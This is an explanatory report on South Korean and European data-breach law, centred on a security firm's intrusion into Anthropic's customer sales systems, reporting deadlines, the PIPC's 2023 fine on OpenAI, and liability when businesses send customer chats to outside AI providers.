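Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach customers' messages to Claude, Claude's answers, Anthropic's source code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If this is right, nothing that an employee in Seoul typed into Claude leaked. But Anthropic is so far the only source for this claim, and it complains that Cathedral has not disclosed everything it did in the systems. The claim must therefore rest on Anthropic's own logs, which the PIPC can ask to see.

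Some of the leaked items, such as a company's plan and monthly bill, are commercial information, whereas PIPA protects living individuals. But when a record links these items to a named employee with a work email address, the whole record is also about that person. A usage figure may then show how much the employee relies on Claude, which they might not want colleagues or a rival firm to know.

As with the Mixpanel records, a fraudster could use the data. For example, the person who manages a Korean firm's Claude contract could receive an email that addresses her by name, gives the correct plan and last month's spending, and asks her to pay a renewal invoice to the fraudster's bank account. Nobody has reported such a message, and the one company known to have seen the data is a security firm, so the risk is much smaller than it would be after a criminal attack.

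A customer's data settings would have made little difference. To run its sales operation, Anthropic needs the details of the staff who sign the contract and hold the accounts, even at a company with zero data retention. An organisation whose chats Anthropic never uses for training is also in the customer database.

### The dispute over the rules

Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not fully following the vulnerability programme's rules, though it does not appear to have said publicly which rule Cathedral broke. It also accuses Cathedral of not disclosing all of its activity inside the systems and of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security.

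Cathedral responds that it followed best practice in security research, kept its access to data to the absolute minimum and disclosed its findings through the programme in October. Its spokesperson declined to comment further, so most of its case comes from the draft write-up. Cathedral argued there that flaws in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations, and that American companies should take this as a warning.

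How convincing "the absolute minimum" is depends on what a researcher needs to prove. One record is enough to show that unauthorized access is possible, but showing how far an intruder could get, as Cathedral wanted to do, requires looking in several places. Still, salary details and internal conversations are private whatever the researcher's purpose, and the people they concern had not agreed to help with a test. An outsider cannot settle the matter without the programme's rules and a full log of what Cathedral opened.

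Whether Cathedral kept to the rules matters less under Korean law than it does between the companies, because Anthropic's customers lost control of their details either way. The Korean definition of a leak excludes disclosures that a controller makes voluntarily, but this exception probably doesn't cover the incident. Anthropic had invited researchers to test its security, which is not the same as deciding to hand over customer records, and it can hardly rely on the invitation while maintaining that Cathedral went beyond it. Anthropic has in any case reported the incident to the PIPC as a leak. Good intentions on Cathedral's part would reduce the harm without changing the classification, as with the researchers who found DeepSeek's open database.

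Cathedral has promised Anthropic in writing that it will delete the data it accessed and not use it further. This is probably the most useful step anyone has taken for the people in the records, but neither company has described any outside check that the data was deleted. Cathedral's write-up had also reached government officials and a newspaper by late October. There is no sign that the write-up contained customer records, but the PIPC may want to know what Cathedral kept, where it stored the material, and who else saw it before the deletion.

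### From discovery to notice

The first two dates below come from Anthropic's email to its customers, which iNews24 obtained. The last column counts from the day Anthropic says it learned of the intrusion.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Cathedral enters Anthropic's systems | −2 |
| 10 October | Anthropic learns of the intrusion and cuts off access | 0 |
| 26 October | *The Washington Post* publishes its article | 16 |
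| 31 October | Anthropic reports a leak to the PIPC | 21 |
| 7 November | Anthropic tells business customers in Korea and abroad | 28 |
| 9 November | Korean media report the leak; the PIPC is still reviewing Anthropic's report | 30 |
| 10 November | The PIPC opens a formal investigation | 31 |

Anthropic notified the customers 12 days after the Post's article. Korean IT managers who read the international press in late October could have known that someone had gained access to Anthropic's sales systems, and by 29 October that those systems contained customer contact details. They could not have known whether their own companies were involved.

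서 and 최 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 정보 유출 인지 21일 뒤 신고*, compare the 21 and 28 days with the 72 hours that Korean law generally allows. They asked Anthropic for its position and received no answer. Anthropic may have spent part of the time working out whose details the systems contained. That would be natural if, as Anthropic says, the intruder had told it only part of the story. But Anthropic has not offered this explanation publicly, and by the end of October it had already described the customer data to the Post in general terms.

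The email went to the customer companies, but the people named in the records are mostly those companies' employees. They may not have heard about the leak unless their employer passed the email on.

### A hundred accounts or a hundred companies

Korean reports give the size of the leak as *100여*, which means a little over 100. They disagree about what there were 100 of.

In their first article, 서 and 최 attributed to the PIPC a figure of just over 100 business accounts. 김 (2026) also counted accounts in *앤스로픽 클로드, 국내 기업 계정 100여개 정보 유출*. But NewsWay's *'클로드' 국내 기업용 계정 정보 유출* (2026) reported a leak of account information from just over 100 companies. In Korean, the two phrases differ only in whether the number comes before or after the word for "account", so a reporter could easily turn one into the other. Two days later iNews24 itself published the second reading when 최 (2026), in *앤트로픽 기업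 계정 정보 유출 후폭풍*, explained the figure as the number of Korean companies affected.

The number of people affected depends on whether an account means one employee's login or a whole company. Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, provides Claude Enterprise to about 70,000 people. If an account is a login, a hundred accounts would be about 0.14 per cent of those users, and the whole Korean leak might involve a handful of firms. If an account is a company, the number of people could be far higher, since a single customer may have several contacts and many users in Anthropic's records.

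The two readings might also be equivalent. Anthropic's records include a plan and spending figures, which normally belong to an organisation's contract, so a "business account" may cover a whole company. In that case, 100 accounts would be roughly 100 companies, and the figure would still not give the number of people.

"Accounts" is the safer word for now because the reports that cite the PIPC use it, and ZDNet Korea's *새 모델 내놓은 앤트로픽, 개인정보 유출 조사 받는다* (2026), published on the day the investigation opened, describes the number of affected companies as not yet confirmed. 최 gave no source for the count of companies. Neither the PIPC nor Anthropic appears to have published how many people the records name, which is the figure that matters most under a law about individuals.

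### The Korean customers

Anthropic has not named the affected customers or disclosed how many Korean companies use Claude Enterprise, so outsiders cannot tell what share of those companies the leak reached. The closest figure it publishes covers customers of all its products worldwide. At the end of September, more than 11,900 of them had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months.

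On 11 November 최 asked the companies known to use Claude Enterprise what they knew about the leak. CJ OnStyle, a home-shopping business, had made Claude its official AI platform in June for work such as choosing products and producing broadcasts. It had confirmed that it was not affected. Samsung SDS, which supplies Claude to its own staff and about 20 affiliates, and LG CNS, which is extending Claude across the LG group, both said they could not confirm whether the leak included them. CJ OnStyle's reply suggests that a customer could find out by then whether it was affected, so the other two may have known more than they wished to say, or may still have been checking a much larger number of accounts.

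Someone at another IT services firm that uses the product told 최 that companies should check their defences against fraudulent emails and that the firm was waiting for the results of Anthropic's further investigation. An AI industry source called the leak embarrassing because Anthropic had won Korean business customers by presenting itself as strong on security and trust.

Many Korean companies use Claude by other routes. Developers at the internet company Naver and the games company Nexon use Claude Code, and Hanwha Solutions, an energy and chemicals business, gets Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. Contracts and logins differ between these arrangements. Bedrock customers deal with Amazon for access, so Anthropic may hold fewer details about their staff, though they could still appear in its sales records if they had been in contact with it. An industry source warned that there was no basis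 for linking any particular company to the leak, but expected the incident to prompt companies to review which outside programs can reach their systems, whether or not the leak included them. Their own legal duties may also give them a reason to do so.

### What the PIPC is examining

Anthropic's report led the PIPC to begin a preliminary review to check what the company had told it. On 9 November a PIPC official said further investigation would be needed to confirm how the incident happened and how much damage it did. The PIPC opened a formal investigation the next day. This was about a day after the first Korean news reports, but the PIPC had already had the case for ten days, so the coverage may not have prompted the investigation.

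The PIPC is investigating how the leak happened, how much personal information got out, and whether Anthropic broke PIPA, according to *개보위, 앤트로픽 개인정보 유출 사고 정식 조사 착수* (안 and 서, 2026). ZDNet Korea expects the argument to centre on the true extent of the leak and on Anthropic's protective measures. The timing of the report and the notice will presumably matter too, since Anthropic could be fined up to 30 million won for each one that was late.

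On protective measures, the facts about the outside software are likely to matter most. A sales or administrative tool may need to read some customer records to do its job. The investigators can ask how much more it could reach, whether Anthropic had reviewed its permissions, and why the monitoring that detected some of Cathedral's activity did not stop it on the first day. Anthropic told 서 and 최 that it recognised the need for further improvement and would keep strengthening the security and monitoring of third-party software. Lydia Hallie, a member of its technical staff, wrote much the same on X. A company can meet its legal duties and still find something to improve, so these statements do not admit a violation, but they make it harder to argue that nothing more could have been done.

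The day before the investigation opened, Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and described at length how it had tested them for dangerous behaviour and misuse. ZDNet Korea noted that those tests have little to do with this case, which concerns who and what had access to a company's internal systems.

Although Anthropic also notified customers outside South Korea, the PIPC appears to be the only privacy regulator that has announced an investigation of this leak. If the records include people in the European Union, the intrusion would also be a breach under the GDPR. Anthropic has not published a breakdown by country.

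As of early December 2026, the PIPC appears to have published no findings. It has not said how many people or companies the leak affected, which details leaked for each, or whether Anthropic's security fell short of what the law requires. It has neither confirmed nor disputed Anthropic's statement that conversations could not be accessed.

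## When a provider must report a leak

Anthropic reported the leak of Claude business accounts to the PIPC 21 days after it learned of the intrusion, and told its customers a week later. South Korean law generally allows 72 hours for each step. Anthropic therefore appears to have been late, but the 72 hours start when a company "becomes aware" of a leak, and the law does not define awareness. The law also exempts some leaks from reporting.

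### Report and notice in South Korea

Article 34 of PIPA requires a controller to notify the people whose information leaked and, in more serious cases, to report the leak to the PIPC or KISA as well. The details are in a government decree, available in English as the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act*. Both deadlines are 72 hours after the controller becomes aware of the leak.

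Notice is due even if the leak affects only one person. A report is due in any of these cases:

- The leak affects at least 1,000 people.
- It includes sensitive information, such as details of someone's health, or unique identification information, such as a passport number.
- It results from illegal outside access to the systems or devices on which the controller handles personal information.

A provider must report a leak of even one person's record if it involves sensitive information or hacking. The 1,000-person minimum does not apply in either case. Ko and colleagues conclude that companies must report every leak that results from a cyberattack.

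If a support worker at an AI company emails one user's chat to the wrong customer, the company must tell the user within 72 hours. It must also report the leak to the PIPC if the user had asked about a diagnosis, but not if the chat was about a recipe. People tell chatbots a great deal about their health, politics and sex lives, so a provider will usually have to report a leak of conversations, however small.

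A controller can postpone notifying the people affected while it takes urgent steps to stop the leak from spreading, such as blocking the intruder's route or recovering the data. A natural disaster or another unavoidable cause can excuse a delay in notifying them or in reporting to the regulator. The controller need not report to the regulator if it has found out how the information leaked and has greatly reduced the risk to the people affected, for instance by getting the data back and deleting it, but it must still notify them.

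A notice must cover five points: which information leaked, when and how it leaked, what people can do to limit the harm, what the controller is doing about it and how it will compensate people, and whom to contact. The 2026 amendment added information on claiming damages and on dispute resolution. According to a 2024 leak manual from Gyeongsang National University, "some member information" is too vague, and the notice must list every leaked item without an "etc." and may not merge home and office numbers into "phone number".

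If the controller has no way to contact the people affected, it must post the notice on its website for at least 30 days. OpenAI says it cannot trace the owners of 53 images that its agents posted, so this rule would matter if any of the images identified someone in South Korea.

### The European rules

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller must report a breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A report made after 72 hours must explain the delay. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected only if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, with no fixed deadline in hours. The GDPR's preamble recommends telling them "as soon as reasonably feasible", in cooperation with the regulator, according to GDPR-Text. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate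 effort, the controller can make a public announcement instead. If the controller hasn't told people, a regulator that thinks the risk is high can order it to.

| | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Which leaks to report to the regulator | 1,000 people or more, sensitive or unique identification information, or illegal outside access | All breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
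| Time limit for the report | 72 hours | Without undue delay, and within 72 hours where feasible |
| Which leaks to tell people about | All | Those likely to put people at high risk |
| Time limit for the notice | 72 hours | Without undue delay |

In Europe, providers must report more leaks to the regulator than to the people affected, while in South Korea they must notify those people even of leaks too small to require a report to the PIPC.

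National regulators in the EU have used their own reporting forms, so a company with users in several countries may have to describe the same breach in different ways. The European Data Protection Board, which brings these regulators together, has issued a draft common template, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (2026).

### Suspected leaks

Until September 2026, a South Korean data controller had to notify only the people whose information it knew had leaked. In December 2025 the lawmaker Hyungyup Kwon proposed widening this duty, arguing that the law left others exposed to further harm (The Asia Business Daily's *Expanding Notification Recipients in the Event of a Data Breach... Amendment Proposed*). The government promulgated an amended Personal Information Protection Act on 10 March 2026, and it took effect on 11 September (Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information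 Protection Act (Act No. 21445) entered into force* (2026)).

Controllers must now also give notice of a possible leak in two situations. The first is when somebody has gained unauthorised access to a system that holds personal information and there are signs of a leak, but the controller has difficulty working out whose information was involved. The second is when some of the controller's records have turned up in illegal trade and other people's records have probably leaked too. If a chatbot company found 500 of its users' records for sale, all from a database of two million users, it might have to warn all two million.

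A controller must notify people when there is a high and reasonable likelihood that their information has leaked, which is the PIPC's standard according to MLex's *South Korea's revised privacy rules take effect with tougher penalties* (2026). An intrusion alarm alone does not trigger this duty. The controller has 72 hours to tell people which kinds of information may be involved, when and how the leak may have happened, and how they can limit the harm and seek redress.

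It is less clear whether the controller must also report a suspected leak to the PIPC. Shin & Kim read the amended Act as requiring both notice and a report, but the draft decree they describe sets a 72-hour limit only for the notice. A company that finds an intruder would be unwise to withhold a report because of this gap.

The amendment also extended both duties to forged, altered or damaged personal information, so a ransomware attack can now require a report and a notice even if the attackers copied nothing. A company that accidentally deletes the only copy of its users' chats may also have to notify them of the loss. The change brings South Korea closer to the European definition of a breach.

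### What it means to become aware

Companies often discover a leak in stages. Suppose that on Monday a security tool flags an unusually large download. On Tuesday an engineer confirms that an intruder was in the system, and on Friday the logs show that the intruder copied a customer list. The 72-hour reporting deadline falls on Thursday if awareness means the first alarm, on Friday if it means a confirmed intrusion, and on the following Monday if it means a confirmed loss of personal information.

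The decree's wording does not support counting the reporting deadline from the first alarm, because it refers to awareness of a loss, theft or leak of personal information, and an alarm is at most a sign of one. Counting from the first alarm would give people the earliest warning and stop companies from gaining time by ignoring their own security tools. But most alarms turn out to be harmless, and reporting them all would make the few that matter hard to notice.

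A confirmed intrusion is easier to date, and by then the company knows that something is wrong, but the intruder may have entered a system that holds no personal information. According to Hwawoo, a Korean law firm, the Network Act, South Korea's law on online services, as amended from 1 October 2026, separately requires companies to report an intrusion within 24 hours of learning of it. If learning of any intrusion also counted as learning of a leak, PIPA's new rule on suspected leaks would be largely unnecessary.

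The wording best fits the reading that a company becomes aware of a leak when it confirms a loss of personal information. This reading rewards slow investigation, and a company that never checked its logs would never become aware of a leak. The decree limits such delay. A controller that has not yet confirmed which information leaked, or when and how, must still report on time with what it knows and add the rest as soon as it is confirmed. Awareness therefore cannot depend on having a complete list of the stolen records.

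Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on breach notification, a controller is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a first alert, the controller may investigate briefly before the 72-hour reporting period begins, but it must start investigating promptly. South Korea's PIPC could reasonably adopt the same approach, although European guidance does not bind it.

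The Gyeongsang manual includes a completed sample of the PIPC's report form, which has separate entries for when the leak happened and when the organisation learned of it. In the sample, a contractor copies student records on the evening of 4 March 2024. Staff notice the downloads at 10 a.m. on 21 March, during a monthly log check. By noon they have traced them to the contractor's computer, and an hour later they have confirmed what it contains. The form gives 21 March as the date of awareness, and the university reports the leak the next day.

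The university is on time even though the leak is 17 days old, because the time limit does not start when the leak happens. The example is less helpful for harder cases, since the staff confirm the leak three hours after first suspecting it, while a large company can take weeks.

The company may also depend on a supplier for the facts. According to the manual, a controller whose supplier has leaked information should give notice without delay once the supplier tells it. OpenAI published its notice of the Mixpanel breach a day after it received the affected records. That is well within 72 hours if OpenAI became aware of the leak when the records arrived. If it became aware when Mixpanel first warned it, the notice may have been late, even though OpenAI did not yet know whose details were in the file.

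### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

The PIPC has penalised OpenAI for reporting a leak late. ChatGPT used a cache, a fast temporary store that saves a service from repeatedly looking up the same data in its main database. OpenAI's servers communicated with the cache through an open-source library that had a bug. OpenAI explained that if a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in the connection and go to whoever used it next. For example, a subscriber might ask for her billing page, and the next person whose request used the same connection could see her details.

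At 5 p.m. Seoul time on 20 March 2023 (1 a.m. Pacific time), OpenAI changed its servers in a way that greatly increased the number of cancelled requests. Until 2 a.m. the next day in Seoul, some ChatGPT Plus subscribers could see other subscribers' names, email addresses, billing addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of their card numbers. Some users also saw the titles of other people's chats. The PIPC counted 687 affected subscribers in South Korea.

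The PIPC began investigating in March on its own initiative, after OpenAI published a notice and the press covered the bug. On 26 July it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about 2,800 US dollars, for not reporting the leak within 24 hours of learning of it (The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*). The 72-hour limit did not yet exist. Under the old rules, which the PIPC still describes on its English website, online services had to report a leak within 24 hours even if it affected only one user, while other controllers had five days and had to report only leaks that affected at least 1,000 people.

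The fine was for the delay alone. The PIPC asked technical experts to examine the bug, a previously unknown flaw in an open-source component, and concluded that OpenAI had not neglected the protective measures generally expected of a company. Asia IP's *South Korea's PIPC imposes administrative sanctions on OpenAI* (2023) reports that the PIPC found insufficient grounds to conclude that OpenAI had failed in its legal duty to protect the data. OpenAI's own server change had turned a rare fault into a frequent one, but the legal duty is to take suitable precautions, and a company can do so and still be affected by an unknown bug.

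The PIPC also reviewed ChatGPT's privacy policy and sign-up process. The policy was available only in English and was unclear about OpenAI's suppliers, how it deleted data, and who represented it in South Korea. OpenAI did not ask users for consent in the way Korean law requires. It also accepted users from the age of 13, while Korean law requires a guardian's consent for children under 14. OpenAI replied that it was new to serving a global audience and promised to comply by 15 September, when an earlier amendment of PIPA was due to take effect.

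The PIPC accepted this and recommended that OpenAI inspect its systems, prevent a repeat of the bug, comply with PIPA and cooperate with further monitoring. The Korea Times' *ChatGPT fined $2,829 for exposing personal info of 687 Korean users* reported that, in the same announcement, the PIPC said it had ordered Meta to pay 7.4 billion won for collecting personal information for advertising without consent. That is about 2,000 times OpenAI's fine.

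The ruling shows that the PIPC will penalise a foreign company for a late report even when it finds no fault with the company's security. It is less useful for judging when a company counts as aware of a leak, because the published accounts do not give the time when the PIPC started counting the 24 hours. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline on 20 March and told the public on 24 March that payment details had been exposed. It may have needed part of that time to discover that the bug had exposed more than chat titles.

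Under today's rules, OpenAI might not have had to report the bug. Fewer than 1,000 people in South Korea were affected, nobody had broken into OpenAI's systems, and partial card numbers are neither sensitive information nor unique identification information. OpenAI would have had to report it if the PIPC counted affected users worldwide, or if even one of the exposed chat titles revealed something like an illness. Either way, OpenAI would have had to tell the 687 subscribers within 72 hours.

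### Anthropic's 21 and 28 days

Anthropic's leak differs from OpenAI's because an outsider got into the company's systems. A company must report such a leak no matter how many people it affects, so Anthropic had to report it regardless of whether the "100" in Korean press reports refers to accounts or companies.

There are two arguments that Anthropic did not have to report the leak. The first is that the decree covers "illegal" outside access, and Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's own security programme. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's complaint that Cathedral broke the rules. The second is that the decree exempts information that the controller has recovered or had deleted. Anthropic knows how Cathedral got in, and 서 and 최 report that Anthropic has Cathedral's written confirmation about deleting the data.

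This second argument has some force, because a security firm poses much less risk than a criminal. But no outside verification has been made public, and neither company has said when Cathedral confirmed the deletion. If the confirmation came after the 72 hours, it would be odd for it to excuse a report that was already overdue. Even if the exemption applies, Anthropic still had to tell the people affected.

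The next question is when the 72 hours began. The table gives the result for each meaning of awareness.

| Meaning of "aware" | Start of the 72 hours | End | Report on 31 October | Notice on 7 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 8 October at the earliest | 11 October | Up to 20 days late | Up to 27 days late |
| Confirmed intrusion | 10 October | 13 October | 18 days late | 25 days late |
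| Confirmed loss of personal information | Unknown, but no later than 31 October | No later than 3 November | On time only if Anthropic became aware on or after 28 October | At least 4 days late |

The first row uses the day Cathedral entered, because Anthropic has not said when its monitoring first flagged the activity. The last row is based on the report itself. Anthropic must have known about a leak of personal information to report one on 31 October, so even on the most generous reading its notice was due by 3 November, unless one of the exceptions applied. The exception for urgent measures seems a poor fit, because Anthropic had cut off Cathedral's access three weeks earlier.

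The case against Anthropic over reporting depends on what it learned on 10 October, and the Korean coverage is ambiguous about this. The headline of 서 and 최's article counting the 21 days refers to awareness of an information leak, but the text states that on 10 October Anthropic learned of an outside *intrusion*. Anthropic could argue that it then had to study its logs to find out whether Cathedral had opened any customer records. The Supreme Court's 2014 judgment on data that nobody has viewed gives this argument some support.

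This argument gets weaker with each day that passes. A company expects its sales systems to hold customer contact details, so a confirmed intruder there is strong evidence that a third party could read them. Three weeks is a long time to investigate access that had already ended, particularly when the intruder had come forward and was in contact with the company. It would be hard to call this investigation "short" under the European approach.

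The suspected-leak rule makes Anthropic's position on the notice even harder to defend. The rule had been in force for four weeks when Cathedral entered. It was written for companies that have found unauthorised access but cannot yet tell whose information leaked, so a company can no longer justify its silence by saying it was still working out whom to tell. Anthropic could still argue that the signs of a leak on 10 October were too few to meet the standard of high likelihood. The strength of that argument depends on what Cathedral told it that day.

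Anthropic also sent its notice to customer companies, while the law requires notice to the people whose information leaked. Anthropic may be able to justify this for any records it held on its customers' behalf, but it appears to have held the contact details in its sales systems on its own behalf.

The report appears late under the better interpretation of the law, and the notice appears late under any interpretation, but this assessment does not draw on the logs or the emails between the two companies. The PIPC has not ruled on whether either was late.

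### The cost of being late

Two months after the 2026 amendment took effect, 서 and 최 reported that the maximum administrative fine was 30 million won for each late step. Anthropic's maximum fine for two late steps would therefore be 60 million won, or about 40,000 US dollars. OpenAI's 2023 fine was 12 per cent of the maximum for one breach.

A fine of this size gives a large company little reason to report quickly. A report can lead to an investigation and then to a surcharge based on the company's revenue, so a company concerned only with money might risk the fine and hope that nobody found out.

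Under the 2026 rules, the PIPC can raise a surcharge by up to 30 per cent if a company misses the reporting deadline and also fails to take steps to contain the harm, such as warning people, according to Financial News. A surcharge of 10 billion won could rise by 3 billion won, which is 100 times the maximum fine for a late report. The increase applies only if the PIPC imposes a surcharge for something else, such as poor security. OpenAI paid no surcharge in 2023, so this rule would not have increased its penalty.

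The PIPC has also announced a guidance period for the new system until 31 December 2027. Regulators generally use such periods to correct companies before punishing them, so this one could help Anthropic with the duty to warn of a suspected leak. It seems less likely to excuse a late report of a confirmed leak, because the 72-hour limit for such reports dates from 2023.

### Whether early reports are worth having

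Companies often object that a report written within three days will be incomplete and may be wrong. BSA, a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made a strong version of this objection to the PIPC in July, when the suspected-leak rule was still a draft (BSA, 2026). It argued that companies afraid of the higher penalties would send warnings about incidents that turned out to be harmless, and that people would learn to ignore the warnings. It also argued that firms with similar facts would reach different conclusions, since the draft did not explain which signs of a leak were enough to require notice. It added that security staff would have to document their decisions about notice when they were most needed to contain the attack.

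BSA also warned that an early notice could help attackers by confirming that their method had worked, and that some attackers might set off false alarms to distract a company's security team. The first worry seems minor, since an attacker who has copied a database usually knows it. The second is more plausible, though BSA gave no example of it happening.

The objection can be answered fairly well for reports to a regulator, because the decree lets a company send what it knows and correct it later, and regulators are used to incomplete information. OpenAI's first Mixpanel statement, for example, left out some ChatGPT users, but this did little harm if, as the company says, it had already written to them. An early report also lets the PIPC ask a company to preserve its logs before they are overwritten.

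BSA's argument is stronger for warnings to the public. A person who receives five warnings about possible leaks may not read the sixth, which could be the one that matters. But a warning that arrives four weeks late is of little use against a fraudulent email sent in the first week. BSA offered no evidence of how many people stop reading such warnings.

BSA proposed that companies should have to warn people only when there is a real risk of serious harm, which is close to the European rule. But European regulators hear about nearly every breach that carries any risk, so they can overrule a company that decides not to tell people. In South Korea, by contrast, a company that leaks the names and email addresses of 900 people through its own mistake does not have to tell the PIPC. Under BSA's proposal, the company could also decide that the risk was too small to tell those people, and nobody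 outside it might ever know about the leak.

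## Who is responsible when a business uses someone else's AI

An online shoe shop in Busan answers customers' questions by chat. A customer writes that her boots have not arrived, gives her address, and mentions that she needs them after a foot operation. The shop's software sends the chat through an API to an AI company in the United States, whose model summarizes it for the support staff. The customer has a contract with the shop and has probably never heard of the AI company. If an intruder copies the chat from the AI company's servers, both companies have duties towards her, which depend on why the AI company had the chat.

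### Chats that an outside model summarises

A shop that has an AI company summarise its customer chats is the controller, because it wants the summaries and decides what to do with them. The AI company works for the shop's benefit and is its entrustee, or processor in European terms. Under Article 26 of PIPA, the shop needs a written contract with the AI company, must publish the company's name and task where customers can easily find them, and must train and supervise the company. The training duty suits a local call centre better than a global AI developer. The AI company may not use the chats for anything beyond its task or pass them to others, and it needs the shop's consent before it subcontracts the work.

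Because the chat goes to the United States, the rules on transfers abroad apply too. Under the English wording in Prighter's *Cross-Border Transfer of Personal Information*, the shop does not need separate consent if it must entrust the data to a company abroad to make or perform its contract with the customer and discloses the transfer in its privacy policy. The shop could argue that answering complaints is part of selling boots. It is less certain that an AI summary is necessary, since the staff could read the chat themselves.

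Both companies must protect the chat. The shop must guard what it controls, such as the key that authorises its API requests, and the AI company must secure its servers. Article 26 extends most of a controller's duties to the entrustee and allows the PIPC to impose a surcharge on the entrustee directly.

The extended duties include those in Article 34, so formally both companies must report a leak and notify the customers. In practice the shop will usually have to write to customers, because the AI company may have only the text of the chats and no reliable way to reach them. If the two companies learn of the leak on different days, each has its own 72 hours. European law is simpler, since the processor has to tell only the controller, which handles any reporting and notification.

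A customer who wants compensation has an easier claim against the shop than against the AI company. Article 39 of PIPA lets people claim damages from a controller that broke the law, and the controller has to prove that it was not at fault. Article 26 does not extend Article 39 to entrustees, so a claim against the AI company would probably rest on the general law of wrongful harm, under which the customer has to prove fault. Article 26 also helps the customer by treating the AI company as the shop's employee if the company causes damage by breaking PIPA in the course of its task.

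The shop may then have to pay as an employer would, unless it took due care in choosing and supervising the AI company, according to the lawyer 황 (2026), in *[디엘지 law 인사이트] 글로벌AI에 맡긴 고객 개인정보 유출과 기업 대비책*. This defence rarely succeeds. 황 cites a Seoul High Court judgment, upheld by the Supreme Court, against a company that had neither checked for itself whether its contractor's security software was in place nor carried out a real security inspection where the contractor worked.

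In Europe, the customer could sue either company under Article 82 of the GDPR. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions. If both companies are responsible for the damage, each is liable to her for the full sum, and the one that pays can recover the other's share.

### Chats that the AI company keeps for training

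The AI company may also keep the chats and use them to improve its models. Cho Soo-young, a law professor at Sookmyung Women's University in Seoul, analyses this arrangement in a December 2026 report from KISA. 최 (2026) reports in *업무 위탁 개인 정보, AI가 학습했다면 위법 소지...활용 범위 명확히 해야* that Cho regards summaries and draft replies made at a business's request as simple entrustment. If the AI company keeps the text to improve its own models, it may be acting for its own purposes, and the transfer may then count as provision to a third party. The shop would have to tell its customers who receives their information and why, and get their consent, unless it had another legal ground.

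The customer gave the shop her details to get her boots, and she has not agreed to help improve an AI model. She cannot opt out either, because the setting that stops training in the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini is controlled by the account holder, here the shop. What happens to her words therefore depends on which account and terms the shop chose.

Cho's classification fits best when the shop has accepted terms that allow training, because the shop has then handed over the chats partly for the AI company's benefit. If the terms forbid training and the AI company trains on the chats anyway, it is hard to say that the shop provided them for that purpose. The AI company has broken the ban on using entrusted data for anything beyond the entrusted task, and the shop's fault, if any, is poor supervision.

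A provider could argue that training also serves the shop, because better models produce better summaries. This is a fair point if the provider adapts a model for that shop alone, but much weaker if it trains a general model that it also sells to the shop's competitors. The provider could also rely on Article 17 of PIPA, which allows information to go to a third party without consent for a purpose reasonably related to the original one, taking into account any disadvantage to the person and safeguards such as encryption. However, few customers would see training a general-purpose model as related to dealing with a late parcel.

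An exception for AI development will provide another legal ground from 9 March 2027. 박 (2026) reports in *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야* that the draft decree would require companies to appoint someone responsible for the data and delete it once they no longer need it, and that it sets out how the PIPC will review their plans. It is not yet clear whether an AI company could use the exception for data it holds on a customer's behalf.

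Two criminal judgments from 2026 support Cho's focus on purpose. In February, South Korea's Supreme Court overturned a judgment against an insurance agent whom prosecutors had charged, as a controller, with misusing a policyholder's details. The court reasoned that an agent who collects such details normally does so for the insurer's business, according to a note by Hwawoo. In April, the Supreme Court held that anyone who processes personal information to operate data files for business purposes is normally a controller, even if they obtained the information by hacking or from illegal trade. An AI company that trained on a shop's chats without permission would struggle to argue that it is less responsible than a buyer of stolen data. Article 28 of the GDPR expressly treats a processor that decides its own purposes as a controller for that processing.

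If the training copy leaks, the AI company must report the leak as a controller. It would have to post a notice on its website or ask the shop for help if it has removed the names and addresses it would need to notify people. The customer could sue the AI company under Article 39, which puts the burden of proof on the company. She could also sue the shop for handing over her chat without a legal basis. If the shop had agreed to the training, its careful supervision of the AI company would be a poor defence.

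European regulators would have less reason to penalise a shop whose processor acted without its knowledge. In a December 2023 case about a Lithuanian Covid-19 app, the EU's Court of Justice held that regulators can fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf, but not for what the processor does for its own purposes.

Training also makes the transfer to the United States harder to justify. Korean law lets the shop rely on its privacy policy when it sends data abroad for processing or storage under its contract with the customer. That rule does not cover giving data to a company that will use it for its own purposes, so the shop would usually need separate consent for the transfer.

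### What the contract has to cover

Both laws specify what a contract between a controller and its processor must contain. The Korean column below combines Article 26 of PIPA with the government decree that fills in its details.

| Subject | South Korea | GDPR, Article 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The purpose and scope of the task, and a ban on processing for anything else | Processing only on the controller's documented instructions |
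| Security | Technical and organisational measures, including limits on access | Security suited to the risk, and staff bound to confidentiality |
| Subcontractors | Limits on passing the work on | The controller's written authorisation, and the same duties for the subcontractor |
| Checks | How the controller will inspect the entrustee's handling of the data | Evidence of compliance, and cooperation with audits and inspections |
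| Leaks | No required term, since Article 34 binds the entrustee directly | Help for the controller in reporting breaches |
| End of the contract | No required term, since the law itself requires deletion of data that nobody needs | Deletion or return of the data, as the controller chooses |
| Compensation | Liability if the entrustee breaks its duties | No required term, since Article 82 governs liability |

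Neither law requires a clause that mentions training. A contract limited to "summarising customer chats" excludes training, but a contract for "providing and improving the service" might not, and a small business could easily sign one without noticing. Cho recommends expressly banning the use of customers' information for training or service improvement, and agreeing on who is responsible if something goes wrong. Shin & Kim summarise guidance on AI privacy risks that likewise advises companies using another firm's model through an API to consider how responsibility is divided at the planning stage.

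The PIPC (2023) asked in its August guidance on AI that users of services built on existing models or plug-ins receive instructions and technical documents detailed enough for them to protect personal information. Such instructions matter because a contract clause that limits access has little effect if a shop cannot find the setting.

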